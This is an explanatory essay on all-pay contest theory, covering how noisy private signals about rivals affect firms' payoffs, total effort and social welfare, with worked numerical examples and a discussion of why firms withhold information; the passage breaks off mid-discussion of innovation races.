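# When Competing Firms Share Partial Information About Each Other: Effects on Welfare and the Role of Verifiability

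## Contests, signals and what counts as a gain

In economics, a contest is a competition in which rivals spend resources to win a prize and do not recover what they spent if they lose. Two manufacturers preparing bids for one military contract are in a contest, and so are two laboratories racing for one patent. How much each spends depends on what it believes about the other. A firm that expects a weak opponent can spend less, while one that expects a strong opponent may spend more or give up. Economists have asked what happens, and who gains, when rivals learn something about each other beforehand through an agreement, a regulator's order or spying. The same question now arises for companies that build advanced AI systems.

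The competition to supply the US Air Force with refuelling tankers illustrates the sums involved in such contests. EADS, then the parent company of Airbus, competed with Boeing for about ten years and conceded in March 2011, when Boeing won a contract worth $30 billion (Shalal-Esa, 2011, *EADS*). Chen (2017), in *Spying in Contests*, cites the EADS chairman's figure of over $200 million for what the company had spent on competing, all of which was lost. Boeing had also undercut the EADS price by $2 billion, but a firm bears a price cut only if it wins. In what follows, "effort" means spending that neither the winner nor the loser recovers.

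The usual model is the all-pay contest, which economists call an all-pay auction. Two firms choose their efforts at the same time. The firm with the higher effort always wins, but both bear the cost of their own effort. *The All-pay Auction with Complete Information* (1995) lists research races, political contests and job promotions among its applications. The model leaves out the luck involved in real research. Earlier work cited by Kirkegaard (2010) in *Incomplete Information and Rent Dissipation in Deterministic Contests* finds that adding some luck leaves expected spending unchanged, at least when the firms know each other's strength and a small lead in effort still steeply raises the chance of winning.

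A firm's valuation is what winning is worth to it. Each firm's valuation is either high or low, and only that firm knows which. Values are private, meaning that the prize can be worth different amounts to different firms. With common values, the prize is worth the same to both firms, but they have different information about its worth. A high valuation can also stand for low costs. Szech (2011), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Two Types*, points out that multiplying a firm's valuation and its costs by the same number leaves its behaviour unchanged, so a firm that does its research at half the usual cost competes like one to which the patent is worth twice as much.

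A signal is a piece of evidence about a rival that may be wrong. In Chen's *Information Disclosure in Contests* (2019), a signal is either "high" or "low" and matches the rival's true valuation with probability q, its accuracy, which ranges from 1/2 (uninformative) to 1 (certain). Sharing a signal with accuracy between these extremes is partial disclosure. How much a signal should change a firm's belief also depends on what the firm believed before. If half of all firms have high valuations, a firm that sees a "high" signal of accuracy 0.7 should be 70% confident that its rival's valuation is high. If only one in five firms has a high valuation, it should be about 37% confident.

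It also matters who sees the result. With a private signal, only the recipient sees it. Chen's spying paper mentions Procter & Gamble staff who searched the rubbish of Unilever, its competitor in hair care. A firm in Unilever's position may know that someone searched its rubbish without knowing what they concluded. With a public signal, both rivals see the result, and each knows the other sees it.

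### A worked example

Suppose winning is worth 2 to a firm with a high valuation and 1 to a firm with a low one. Each firm's valuation is high or low with equal probability, independently of the other's. Chen uses the same numbers.

Suppose first that neither firm knows anything about its rival beyond these odds. If a firm chose one fixed effort for each valuation, a rival that worked this out could win by spending slightly more, so each firm randomises. In equilibrium, where each firm's plan is the best it can do given the other's, a low-valuation firm draws its effort uniformly from the range 0 to 0.5, and a high-valuation firm from the range 0.5 to 1.5.

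A direct calculation confirms this. A low-valuation firm that spends b, up to 0.5, wins only if its rival also has a low valuation and has spent less, which happens with probability b. The prize is worth 1 to it, so its expected winnings equal its spending and its expected profit is zero for any b in this range. A high-valuation firm that spends b between 0.5 and 1.5 beats any low-valuation rival and any high-valuation rival that has spent less, so it wins with probability 0.25 + 0.5b. The prize is worth 2 to it, so its expected profit is 2(0.25 + 0.5b) − b = 0.5, whatever b is. Neither type gains by leaving its range, because a high-valuation firm that spends less than 0.5 earns only b, and a low-valuation firm that spends more than 0.5 makes a loss on average.

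Szech explains why the two ranges meet but do not overlap. At any given level of effort, a little more effort raises either type's chance of winning by the same amount. If that increase is just worth the extra effort to the weaker type, it is more than worth it to the stronger type, which will therefore go higher. The prize then always goes to a firm that values it most, which is called allocative efficiency.

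A firm's expected payoff is its average winnings minus its average effort, calculated before it knows its own valuation. Half the time it will earn 0.5 and half the time nothing, so its expected payoff is 0.25. The two firms' total expected effort is 1.25. The prize is worth 1.75 on average to the firm that wins it (2, unless both valuations are low), so this effort uses up more than two thirds of the prize's value.

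Now suppose both firms know both valuations. If the valuations are equal, each firm chooses its effort at random, uniformly between 0 and that valuation. On average, their combined effort equals the value of the prize, so their expected net gain is zero. If one valuation is high and the other low, the stronger firm chooses uniformly between 0 and 1, since the weaker would never exert more than 1. The weaker firm stays out half the time and otherwise chooses uniformly over the same range. Kirkegaard gives the standard formulas for average effort with valuations v1 ≥ v2, which are v2/2 for the stronger firm and v2²/(2v1) for the weaker, or 0.5 and 0.25 here.

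| Valuations | Probability | Total effort, no information | Total effort, complete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |
| One high, one low | 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Both low | 1/4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | 1.25 | 1.125 |

Complete information thus lowers effort on average, but two low-valuation firms exert twice as much effort when each knows the other's valuation is low. When valuations differ, the low-valuation firm now wins one time in four, which reduces allocative efficiency. A firm earns something only when its valuation is high and its rival's is low. It then earns 1, and this happens a quarter of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25, the same as before.

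### Why full knowledge leaves payoffs unchanged

The equality holds beyond these particular numbers. Morath and Münster (2008), in *Private versus complete information in auctions*, proved it for several standard auctions, and Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2010), in *Information sharing in contests*, gave a second proof for contests in which valuations vary continuously.

Under full knowledge, the weaker firm will never spend more than the prize is worth to it, so the stronger firm can secure a payoff equal to the gap between the two valuations, and competition leaves it no more than that. With no knowledge of the rival, a firm must choose one level of effort for all the rivals it might meet. In equilibrium it spends its chance of meeting a weaker rival multiplied by the average valuation of such rivals. This equals the average amount by which weaker rivals' valuations would reduce its payoff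 under full knowledge, so its payoff, averaged over all possible rivals, is the same in both cases.

The second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, offers another way to reach this result. Bidders in that auction do best to bid their true valuation whatever they know about the other bidder, so information changes nothing. Levine, Mattozzi and Modica (2024), in *The tripartite auction folk theorem*, show that an all-pay contest with known valuations ordinarily gives bidders what a second-price auction would give them. The all-pay contest without information does so too.

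In the example, the gain and the loss cancel. A high-valuation firm facing a low-valuation rival spends 1 on average when it knows nothing about the rival and 0.5 when it knows everything, a saving of 0.5. But with full information the rival, which otherwise always spends less, wins one time in four. The prize is worth 2 to the high-valuation firm, so its expected loss is also 0.5.

The exact equality requires firms that are alike beforehand and risk-neutral, with independent valuations. It still holds with more than two firms, but Kovenock and colleagues report that under common forms of risk aversion every firm does strictly better with full sharing. In their example of unequal firms, one valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the other between 0 and some higher limit. The firm with the higher limit always prefers full sharing, while its rival does only if that limit exceeds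 2. *Disclosure Policies in All-pay Auctions with Affiliated Values* (Chen, Serena and Wang, 2019) finds that full disclosure also raises payoffs when valuations tend to be high together or low together. In the laboratory contests of *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, participants spent more on average than equilibrium theory predicts, with many very low efforts and many very high ones.

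In the benchmark case, two firms do equally well whether they know everything about each other or nothing. Chen found that partial knowledge, from private signals of any accuracy strictly between 1/2 and 1, leaves both firms better off than either extreme.

### Whose gain

"Better off" here refers to the firms, whose payoffs are one measure of welfare. Two others are total effort and the effects on outsiders, such as customers, taxpayers and anyone else the result affects. Moving from no information to complete information leaves the firms' payoffs unchanged and cuts total effort by a tenth, which may be good or bad depending on what the effort was.

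In some contests, effort is close to pure waste. Chen's spying paper cites an estimate that rent-seeking, the pursuit of privileges such as monopoly rights, cost the United States 22.6% of its national product in 1985. It also cites an old argument that patent races duplicate research. In other contests, the spending is a transfer. Levine and colleagues treat the effort of turning out voters as having no social value, but distinguish it from lobbying through payments to politicians, where one side's cost is another's income. Effort spent on research may also yield products and knowledge that benefit people outside the contest.

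Kovenock and colleagues put these cases into one formula. Social welfare is the sum of the firms' payoffs plus a weight times total effort, where the weight is the value of a unit of effort to everyone else. Because the payoffs already subtract effort, the weight is zero when effort is pure waste, one when it is a simple transfer, and negative when it harms bystanders.

With the example's numbers, welfare is 0.5 plus 1.25 times the weight when the firms know nothing about each other, and 0.5 plus 1.125 times the weight when they know everything. The two are equal at a weight of zero because complete information saves 0.125 in effort but loses the same amount by sending the prize to the wrong firm one time in eight. At any positive weight, society does better if the firms stay ignorant, and Kovenock and colleagues conclude that banning an industry-wide agreement to share would then help outsiders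 without hurting the firms. At a negative weight, the ranking reverses.

A single weight is crude, though, because it makes every outside effect proportional to effort. Customers care about price and quality, and these can differ greatly between two contests with the same total effort. Claims about how disclosure affects buyers therefore need separate evidence.

### What a rival may be unable to check

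So far we have taken what the firms know as given. When one firm tells another something about itself, the recipient has to decide whether to believe it. "Verifiable" means that the recipient can check, and it can apply to three different properties of the message.

A signal's content is the result that the firm reports, such as that its prototype failed a test, and the content is true if the prototype did fail. The signal's accuracy is how often such a test gives the right answer. A firm can report the result truthfully and still mislead a rival about the test's accuracy. In the example, a rival who believes that a "low" signal has accuracy 0.9 will be 90% sure that it faces a low-valuation firm. If the true accuracy is 0.6, the rival should be only 60% sure, and it will choose its effort based on a false belief.

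Completeness concerns what the firm left out. Suppose a firm runs three independent tests, each 70% accurate, and passes on one "low" result whenever it has any. A low-valuation firm will get at least one about 97% of the time, and a high-valuation firm about 66% of the time. Although the disclosed result is genuine and the test's accuracy is as stated, the recipient should be only 60% sure that the valuation is low, compared with 70% if the firm had run a single test.

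The contest models mostly assume these difficulties away, to different degrees. In Kovenock and colleagues' model, a firm shares hard evidence that fully reveals its valuation, so its rival has nothing left to doubt. Chen's spying paper also considers voluntary disclosure, where a firm might give its rival samples of a new drug. Both firms can see how informative the samples are, and the rival runs the tests itself and keeps the results private. This removes doubts about content and accuracy, but in practice the firm would still have picked the samples. Visible accuracy is itself a substantial assumption. *Know thy enemy* (2025), which studies firms that investigate each other, finds that both can benefit from partial information but may still gather none if neither can observe how accurate the other's signal is.

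Economists call a message cheap talk when it costs nothing to send and the rival cannot check any of it. Commitment, the ability to bind oneself in advance to a disclosure rule and be seen to follow it, can partly replace checking. In Chen's 2019 model, an organiser, such as an industry association, announces before the contest how it will generate the signals and cannot then depart from that rule.

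## The case that partial private disclosure helps both rivals

Chen's spying paper questions the idea that spying is a waste of money if two rivals do equally well knowing everything about each other and knowing nothing. Its reason is that neither extreme is realistic. A company rarely learns everything about a competitor, and it rarely knows what the competitor has learned about it.

Chen's 2019 paper models partial private disclosure in its simplest form. Each firm privately receives one "high" or "low" signal about its rival, and both firms know the signal's accuracy, q. Payoffs rise at any q strictly between 1/2 and 1, and Chen also proves that total effort is lower at any q above 1/2 than with no signal.

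From here on, a "strong" firm has a high valuation and a "weak" firm has a low one, while "high" and "low" in quotation marks refer to signals. The example still has valuations of 2 and 1 with even odds.

### Four kinds of firm

A firm now knows its own valuation and its signal, so there are four kinds of firm. When signals are fairly noisy, each kind draws its effort uniformly from its own range, and the ranges touch without overlapping. Weak firms that saw "high" spend least, followed by weak firms that saw "low", strong firms that saw "low", and finally strong firms that saw "high".

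A firm must be indifferent between all the efforts in its range, so the extra spending needed to move from the bottom to the top must equal the value of the extra wins. Those wins come only against rivals of its own kind, since the firm already beats everyone below and still loses to everyone above. The length of the range is therefore the firm's valuation multiplied by the probability that its rival is of the same kind.

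With an accuracy of 0.65, a weak firm that saw "high" thinks its rival is weak with probability 0.35. A weak rival would also have seen "high", wrongly, with probability 0.35. The firm therefore has a 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225 chance of facing a weak rival that also saw "high". Since the prize is worth 1 to the firm, its range runs from 0 to 0.1225. For a weak firm that saw "low", the corresponding chance is 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, so its range runs from 0.1225 to 0.545. Multiplying the same two probabilities by 2 gives the widths of the strong firms' ranges.

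| Valuation and signal | Effort range | Average effort | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, saw "high" | 0 to 0.1225 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Weak, saw "low" | 0.1225 to 0.545 | 0.33 | 0.105 |
| Strong, saw "low" | 0.545 to 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.755 |
| Strong, saw "high" | 0.79 to 1.635 | 1.21 | 0.365 |

We can calculate the payoffs at the ends of the spending ranges. A strong firm that saw "high" and spends 1.635 always wins, so it earns 2 − 1.635 = 0.365. A strong firm that saw "low" and spends 0.545 beats every weak rival, so it wins with probability 0.65 and earns 2 × 0.65 − 0.545 = 0.755. A weak firm that saw "low" and spends 0.1225 beats only weak rivals that wrongly saw "high", so it wins with probability 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275 and earns 0.2275 − 0.1225 = 0.105.

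No kind of firm gains by moving into another's range. Within any one range, a deviating firm's payoff is linear in its effort, so only the end points need checking. The strong firm that saw "high" comes closest to gaining from a lower effort. By spending 0.1225, it would beat the weak rivals that had correctly identified it as strong and retreated, but it would earn 0.3325, less than the 0.365 it earns by staying in its own range.

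With even odds, the four kinds are equally common, so a firm's expected payoff is the average of the last column, 0.30625, compared with 0.25 when the firms know nothing or everything. The prize still always goes to a firm that values it most, so its average value to the winner is still 1.75. Subtracting the two firms' expected payoffs leaves an expected total effort of 1.1375, compared with 1.25 without signals.

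### Encouragement and discouragement

The same signal moves strong and weak firms in opposite directions. Without any signal, a strong firm in the example spends 1 on average and a weak firm 0.25. After a "high" signal, the strong firm spends 1.21 and the weak firm 0.06. After a "low" signal, the strong firm cuts its spending to 0.67 and the weak firm raises its spending to 0.33. Chen calls the strong firm's increase after a "high" signal the motivation effect and the weak firm's decrease the demotivation effect.

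Firms spend more when they are more likely to be evenly matched, because that is when a little more effort can change who wins. A strong firm already outspends every weak rival, so extra effort helps it only against another strong one and is worth more when a strong rival is more likely. A weak firm can only hope to beat another weak firm, so it spends less after a "high" signal, which makes a weak rival less likely. In an article for a London School of Economics blog, Chen applies this to the tanker contest. Under the model, Boeing would have put more people on its proposal and spent more on lobbying if it had learned that Airbus valued the contract highly.

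A signal can encourage a firm to spend more and still lower its expected payoff. A strong firm's expected payoff falls from 0.755 after a "low" signal to 0.365 after a "high" one, and a weak firm's falls from 0.105 to zero. In the spying paper, which allows many more than two possible signals, Chen shows that evidence of a stronger rival never raises either type's expected payoff. The firms gain on average because they spend more in the contests where spending is more likely to matter and less in the others.

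### Where the savings come from

Splitting total effort by the pair of firms that actually meet shows why an imperfect signal does better than a perfect one.

| Valuations | Probability | No signal | Accuracy 0.65 | Complete information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | 1/4 | 2 | 2.04 | 2 |
| One high, one low | 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| Both low | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Average total effort | | 1.25 | 1.1375 | 1.125 |

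Almost all the saving comes from unequal pairs. The weak firm has usually seen "high" and has more or less given up, while the strong firm has usually seen "low" and does not try as hard. Complete information would save about twice as much in these pairs, but it cancels out that saving by making two weak firms fight harder and sometimes sending the prize to the weaker firm. With signals of accuracy 0.65, equal pairs spend about what they spent before, and the weak firm never beats the strong one.

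Weak firms also gain, which they do not under either extreme. On average across its signals, a strong firm earns 0.56 instead of 0.5, and a weak firm earns 0.0525 instead of nothing. Chen attributes the weak firm's profit to cases in which two weak firms meet and only one has been misled. The misled firm sees "high" and stays near zero, so the other wins at little cost. This could not happen if both saw the same signal.

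The second-price auction is no longer a benchmark here, because each bidder in it would still get 0.25 in the example with private signals. In an all-pay contest, the signals change how much firms spend, and the seller or organiser who would receive that spending collects less.

### What happens as signals improve

For accuracies up to 2/3, the example gives each firm an expected payoff of

49/160 − (5/2)(q − 13/20)²,

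which rises from 0.25 at q = 1/2 to its peak of 0.306 at q = 0.65. Most of the benefit comes early. A signal of accuracy 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, already delivers more than half of the maximum gain.

At q = 2/3 the equilibrium changes form. To see why, compare a strong firm and a weak firm that have both seen "low". They hold the same belief about their rival's valuation, because the signal has nothing to do with their own. They differ in what they expect the rival to have seen about them. Suppose either firm considers spending a little more within the range used by weak firms that saw "low". The extra effort can beat only a weak rival that saw "low". Such a rival has misjudged the strong firm, which happens with probability 1 − q, and has correctly judged the weak firm, which happens with probability q. Extra effort is thus worth more to the strong firm as long as 2(1 − q) is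 greater than q, and that holds only below q = 2/3. For general valuations vh and vl, the condition is (1 − q)vh > q·vl, and the switch comes at

q* = vh/(vh + vl).

This threshold depends on how far apart the valuations are, not on the share of strong firms in the population. If winning were worth 100 times as much to a strong firm as to a weak one, the threshold would be about 0.99, and almost any real signal would leave the four ranges separate.

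Above the threshold, a weak firm cannot keep to a separate range of spending, because its rival has probably identified it as weak and could win almost every time by spending slightly more than the top of that range. The weak firm therefore has to spread its effort, and strong and weak firms that saw "low" choose from the same range with the same probabilities. At an accuracy of 0.8, this shared range runs from about 0.03 to 0.89. In 71% of cases, a weak firm that saw "high" spends less than 0.03 and a strong firm that saw "high" spends between 0.89 and 1.8. In the other 29%, each spends within the shared range. Because the ranges overlap, the weak firm now sometimes wins.

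The payoff in this region is

23/36 − 1/(9(3q − 1)) − q/3,

which starts at 0.306 and returns to 0.25 at q = 1. The table sets out both regions, with values calculated from Chen's formulas.

| Accuracy | Payoff per firm | Total effort | How often a weak firm beats a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 1.250 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.300 | 1.150 | never |
| 0.65 | 0.306 | 1.138 | never |
| 0.7 | 0.305 | 1.075 | 13% |
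| 0.8 | 0.293 | 1.072 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.274 | 1.092 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1.125 | 25% |

At the threshold, total effort drops suddenly from 1.139 to 1.083, but the firms' payoffs do not jump. The firms gain nothing from the drop because the prize now goes to the wrong firm in one out of nine unequal contests, and the value lost equals the effort saved. Total effort is lowest, at about 1.07, near an accuracy of 0.76, where the firms' payoffs are already falling.

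The gain does not depend much on the even odds in the example. With even odds, payoffs rise by 22.5% over the no-signal level. With the same valuations but only one strong firm in five, the best accuracy is about 0.72 and the gain is 29%. If nine firms in ten are strong, the best accuracy is about 0.62 and the gain is 23%.

### Why it can pay to be watched

Chen makes the less obvious claim that a firm can gain from its rival's signal about it, not just from its own signal about the rival. Because the firm knows its own valuation, it can infer what its rival has probably concluded and anticipate the response. A strong firm can expect that a weak rival has seen "high" and more or less withdrawn. A weak firm can expect that a strong rival has seen "low" and is holding back, and that a weak rival has been deterred by a mistaken "high" about a third of the time.

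The example separates the two sources of gain. Suppose one firm discards its signal unread, while its rival still believes that the firm reads it. If the firm is strong, suppose it always spends 0.79, the point where the two strong ranges meet. This is a best choice after either signal, so the firm loses nothing by not knowing which one it received. If the firm is weak, spending 0.1225 works in the same way. The firm's expected payoff is still 0.30625, so in this version of the model the whole gain over 0.25 comes from being watched rather than from reading the signal.

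That extreme split arises because the signals have only two possible results. The spying paper uses signals that can take any value between 0 and 1, with higher readings making a strong rival more likely. The best effort differs with each reading, so a firm earns less if it ignores its signal. In Chen's numerical example, a parameter α measures accuracy, with 0 meaning a worthless signal. At α = 2/3, the lowest reading implies a one-third chance that the rival is strong, and the highest implies a two-thirds chance. A firm then earns 0.310, but it would earn 0.289 if it ignored its own signal while its rival believed it was using it. About two thirds of the gain over 0.25 comes from being watched and one third from watching.

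With these finer readings, firms also no longer need to randomise when signals are noisy. Each firm can choose a definite effort for each reading, because its rival does not know the reading and so cannot predict the effort.

A firm benefits from being watched only if its rival thinks that it is being watched too. Chen shows that if everyone knows a firm has no signal, that firm earns exactly the no-information payoff, however much its rival learns about it, at least while signals are noisy enough to keep strong and weak firms' efforts apart. In the two-result example, a weak rival that saw "high" would in that case spend up to 0.175 instead of 0.1225.

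Each firm earns more than it would with no signals, even if one has better information than the other, as long as both signals are informative but noisy enough to keep the efforts of strong and weak firms apart. If one firm is better informed, the gains are unequal, which gives each firm a reason to send less information than it receives.

### When the signal costs money

Spying costs money. Chen's blog article notes that General Motors, Kodak and BP set up whole units to study their competitors. The spying paper therefore lets each firm choose how accurate a signal to buy before it learns its own valuation, and examines whether the firms still benefit after paying for the signals.

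Under certain conditions on the cost of a signal, there is one symmetric equilibrium, in which both firms buy the same partially informative signal. A worthless signal must cost nothing, the first small improvement must cost almost nothing, and each further improvement must cost more than the last. The marginal cost, which is the cost of a little more accuracy, must also cross the marginal benefit only once, from below. Chen shows that costs meeting this last condition always exist, and that a steeply rising cost is enough to meet it. Neither firm buys a fully informative signal, because a firm gains nothing from a little more accuracy when its rival believes it already knows everything.

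Suppose that in Chen's numerical example a signal of accuracy α costs α³/12. When both firms' signals are equally accurate, the marginal benefit of accuracy is 1/16 for α up to 2/3. The marginal cost, α²/4, reaches 1/16 at α = 1/2, so both firms choose this accuracy. A firm's estimate of the probability that its rival is strong then stays between 37.5% and 62.5%. Each firm earns 0.299 from the contest and pays about 0.010 for its signal, so it nets 0.289, compared with 0.25 if neither firm had spied.

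The general argument does not depend on a particular cost function. Each firm could decline to spy, pay nothing and still benefit from its rival's belief that it was spying. If it buys a signal instead, it must do at least as well as that, and therefore at least as well as in a contest without spying. The result first appeared in Chen's (2016) thesis, *Essays on microeconomic theory and behavioural economics*, which described both firms as strictly better off. The later proof establishes a strict gain when the signals they buy are noisy enough to keep strong and weak firms' efforts separate. For more accurate signals, it establishes only that the firms are no worse off.

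The cost condition excludes some realistic cases. An intelligence unit has to hire staff before it learns anything, and a private investigator may charge a large fee for a first, uninformative report. With set-up costs like these, even a little accuracy is expensive, and the result no longer applies. In the example, the two firms do worse with spying than without it if it costs each of them more than about 0.05, a twentieth of what the prize is worth to a weak firm.

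### From spying to disclosure

Firms that agree to exchange noisy evidence can get the same benefit without the expense. In the cost example, each would keep 0.299 instead of 0.289. Chen therefore argues in a blog article that governments should require competitors to disclose information to each other before wasteful contests, rather than tolerate or subsidise espionage. One of Chen's examples is public procurement, where bribes to officials are hard to detect. If suppliers knew more about each other, they would have less reason to spend heavily on winning, including on bribes. Compulsion matters because a firm left to itself would prefer to receive such evidence without sending any.

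Whether society gains depends on how much the firms' effort is worth to outsiders. The welfare formula from the first section represents the value of a unit of effort to outsiders as a weight. Under this formula, welfare is 0.6125 plus 1.1375 times the weight with private signals of accuracy 0.65, and 0.5 plus 1.25 times the weight with no signals. Partial disclosure therefore gives higher welfare whenever the weight is below one, meaning that a unit of effort is worth less to outsiders than it costs the firm.

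This test is much easier to pass than the one for full disclosure, which fails as soon as effort has any value to outsiders. Noisy private signals waste nothing as long as the ranges stay separate, so the firms keep all the effort they save as profit. Outsiders who benefited from that effort lose, but by less than the firms gain. Accuracies above 2/3 are harder to justify, and make sense mainly when effort harms outsiders enough that reducing it is worth some misallocation.

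For research contests, the weight is hard to determine. If other companies can use the results, the weight may well be above one, and a disclosure rule that reduces effort would then do harm.

### How far the result reaches

The proof covers two firms with two possible valuations, and Chen's 2019 paper leaves larger numbers of firms to later work. The proof does not extend automatically, because it depends on a firm using its signal to judge whether it is evenly matched. With five rivals and a noisy signal about each, a weak firm would see at least one "high" signal most of the time. Chen also describes an equilibrium in which both firms follow the same plan, but does not rule out others in which the firms behave differently even though they are alike.

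Chen's proof relies on two kinds of independence. Valuations are independent, so a firm cannot infer anything about its rival's valuation from its own. The errors in the two signals are also independent, so a firm cannot infer from its own signal whether its rival has been misled. Valuations may be correlated when both firms face the same market or build on the same technology. Chi, Murto and Välimäki (2017), in *All-Pay Auctions with Affiliated Values*, study contests in which high valuations tend to occur together, and find that contestants earn nothing on average whenever the efforts of stronger and weaker types overlap. In Chen's model, by contrast, firms still earn more than 0.25 after the ranges begin to overlap. Correlation also changes how full disclosure compares with no disclosure, since Chen, Serena and Wang found that full disclosure is then better. A noisy signal might still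 be best when valuations are correlated, but Chen's proof does not cover that case.

The signals must also stay private. If both firms see the same result, they can use it to coordinate on either a milder or a fiercer contest. Chen treats this case separately, and *Optimal information exchange in contests* (2021) is devoted to it.

The predicted gain is also small relative to what firms spend. It peaks at 0.056 per firm, while each firm's average effort is 0.569, so overspending by a tenth would cancel the gain from the signals. Participants in the laboratory contests of *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests* overspent. Overspending alone would not reverse the result, since firms might overspend just as much without signals. But the result requires weak firms to back off after bad news, and the many very aggressive bids in those experiments suggest that some people would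 not.

Finally, both firms must know how accurate the signals are. A firm gains from being watched because its rival acts on a correct estimate of what each side can see. In the two-result example, a firm would lose nothing if it secretly stopped reading its signal. Even a small cost of reading it would therefore tempt the firm to stop, and a rival that worked this out would no longer behave in the way that produces the gain.

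## The case that rivals will withhold information anyway

Both firms in the example gain when each receives a noisy signal about the other. But a firm deciding on its own controls only the signal its opponent receives. In the standard all-pay contest, a firm never loses by sending no signal and usually gains.

### Deciding alone

Kovenock and colleagues studied this choice in the case where sharing means full disclosure. Before learning its own valuation, each firm commits either to give its rival hard proof of that valuation or to keep it secret. Sharing is strictly dominated, meaning that secrecy gives a firm a higher expected payoff whatever its rival does.

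If the rival shares its valuation, a silent firm can always secure what it would have earned if both had shared. It can stay out when the rival's valuation is higher and otherwise spend just enough to exceed that valuation. It also gains when its own valuation is slightly below the rival's, because the rival cannot see this and leaves it some chance of a profitable win, whereas mutual sharing would leave it with nothing. If the rival is silent, a firm that reveals its valuation profits only to the extent that the weakest rivals give up, and it would earn more by staying silent too.

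For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas imply that each firm earns 0.167 if both share information or neither does. If only one shares, it earns 0.110 and its rival earns 0.227.

Firms also earn more by withholding information under common values. Suppose a patent is worth the same to both firms, and its value is the sum of two numbers between 0 and 1. Each firm knows one of the numbers. A firm that reveals its number earns nothing on average, because its rival then knows at least as much as it does. A firm that withholds its number earns 0.167 on average, whether or not its rival shares.

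Under an industry-wide agreement, each firm shares only if the other does, so neither can receive information without sending its own. Kovenock and colleagues find that under private values, firms are indifferent between such an agreement and mutual secrecy, so the agreement can arise. Under common values, it never arises, because full sharing would raise effort until neither firm made a profit.

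Little changes if firms decide whether to share after learning their own valuations. It is still an equilibrium for every firm to withhold its information. It is also an equilibrium for every firm to share, but under private values this depends on each firm assuming that a silent rival's valuation equals its own, and competing accordingly. Even then, every firm is exactly indifferent between sharing and staying silent, so a slight change in beliefs could end the sharing.

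### Why a noisier signal pays

In the benchmark case, firms gain jointly from partial sharing but not from full sharing. Chen's spying paper examines whether this gain is enough to make them share. Each firm chooses the accuracy of the signal that its rival will receive. Sending costs nothing, and both firms see both accuracies before they compete. Although these conditions favour sharing, no equilibrium has both firms sending an informative signal.

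The motive to withhold information comes from close contests. A strong firm wants a strong rival to see "low" and relax, and a weak firm wants a weak rival to see "high" and give up. In both cases the rival sees the wrong signal, which happens more often when signals are noisier.

In the example, suppose a firm receives a signal of accuracy 0.65. If it sends one of the same accuracy, its rival spends an average of 1.02 when both firms are strong and 0.24 when both are weak. If it sends nothing, these averages fall to 0.925 and 0.21. The rival then spends more when one firm is strong and the other is weak, but this doesn't harm the firm, because the stronger firm wins those contests anyway.

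### The payoffs from sharing and withholding

Chen's solution for unequal accuracies carries over to the example with two possible signals. Let a be the accuracy of the signal a firm receives and c the accuracy of the one it sends, both between 1/2 and 2/3. As before, the width of each spending range is the firm's valuation multiplied by its chance of meeting a rival of the same kind. A weak firm that saw "high" meets another such firm with probability (1 − a)(1 − c), and a weak firm that saw "low" meets its own kind with probability ac. The weak firms' ranges therefore end at

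s = ac + (1 − a)(1 − c).

The strong firms' ranges are twice as wide, so they end at 3s. The payoffs follow from the ends of the ranges:

- A strong firm that saw "high" earns 2 − 3s.
- A strong firm that saw "low" earns 2a − s.
- A weak firm that saw "low" earns (2a − 1)(1 − c).
- A weak firm that saw "high" earns nothing.

With even odds the four cases are equally likely, and their average is

(1/2)[1 + 1.5a − 2.5(ac + (1 − a)(1 − c))].

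Raising c by a small amount changes this payoff by −1.25(2a − 1) times that amount, so the payoff falls if the firm receives anything informative and stays the same if it receives nothing. If each firm's only choices are to send a signal of accuracy 0.65 or to send nothing, a firm's expected payoff is as follows.

| | Rival sends 0.65 | Rival sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm sends 0.65 | 0.306 | 0.25 |
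| Firm sends nothing | 0.3625 | 0.25 |

This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better by cooperating. Both firms prefer mutual sharing to mutual withholding, but each prefers to withhold if the other shares. The difference is that a firm that shares alone still gets 0.25, the same as if both had withheld, whereas a lone cooperator in a true prisoner's dilemma does worse than if both had defected. Withholding is therefore only weakly dominant, since it gives a firm no advantage when the other also withholds.

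One-sided sharing is therefore also an equilibrium. Chen finds a range of such equilibria, in which one firm sends nothing and the other sends a signal of some accuracy. Very small incentives can determine which one occurs. A firm whose rival sends nothing will stop sending a signal if doing so costs anything, and will start if a regulator pays it a token reward. Persuading both firms to share takes a reward of at least 0.056 each.

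The dominance is weak partly because there are only two possible valuations. Kovenock and colleagues report in a footnote that full sharing is also only weakly dominated with two valuations, but strictly dominated with three or more.

When only one firm withholds information, its rival still knows it is being watched and exerts less effort on average than it would with no signals at all, 0.2125 instead of 0.25 when the rival is weak and 0.925 instead of 1 when it is strong. The rival also receives no signal about the withholder, so it can't aim that effort well. The withholder's advantage is consistent with the earlier finding that a firm can gain from being watched, because that gain came from the rival's belief that it was being watched too.

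At an accuracy of 0.65, the two firms' combined payoff is 0.6125 whether one firm shares or both do, and their total effort is 1.1375 in either case. A firm that withholds while its rival shares therefore only takes 0.056 from the rival. The joint gain from sharing disappears only when the rival stops too, and the rival has no reason to continue because it gets 0.25 either way.

Chen's proof covers signals noisy enough to keep strong and weak firms' efforts separate. The incentive to withhold is at least as clear under full disclosure. In the example, each firm earns 0.25 if both fully reveal their valuations, but a firm that stays silent while its rival fully reveals earns 0.4375.

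### Keeping a discovery secret

Rivals also withhold information to let the other side waste time, a motive that a single round of bidding cannot capture. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, model two firms racing to develop a product such as a vaccine. Each can use existing technology or first search for a faster method. A firm that finds the faster method can patent it and license it to its rival, or keep it secret.

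A firm that patents a new technology can license it to its rival, which speeds up the race, and in the model it can charge the full value of the licence. But the rival also learns from the patent that it is behind. It may then stop searching and develop the product with the old technology, which improves its chances without a licence and lowers the fee it will accept.

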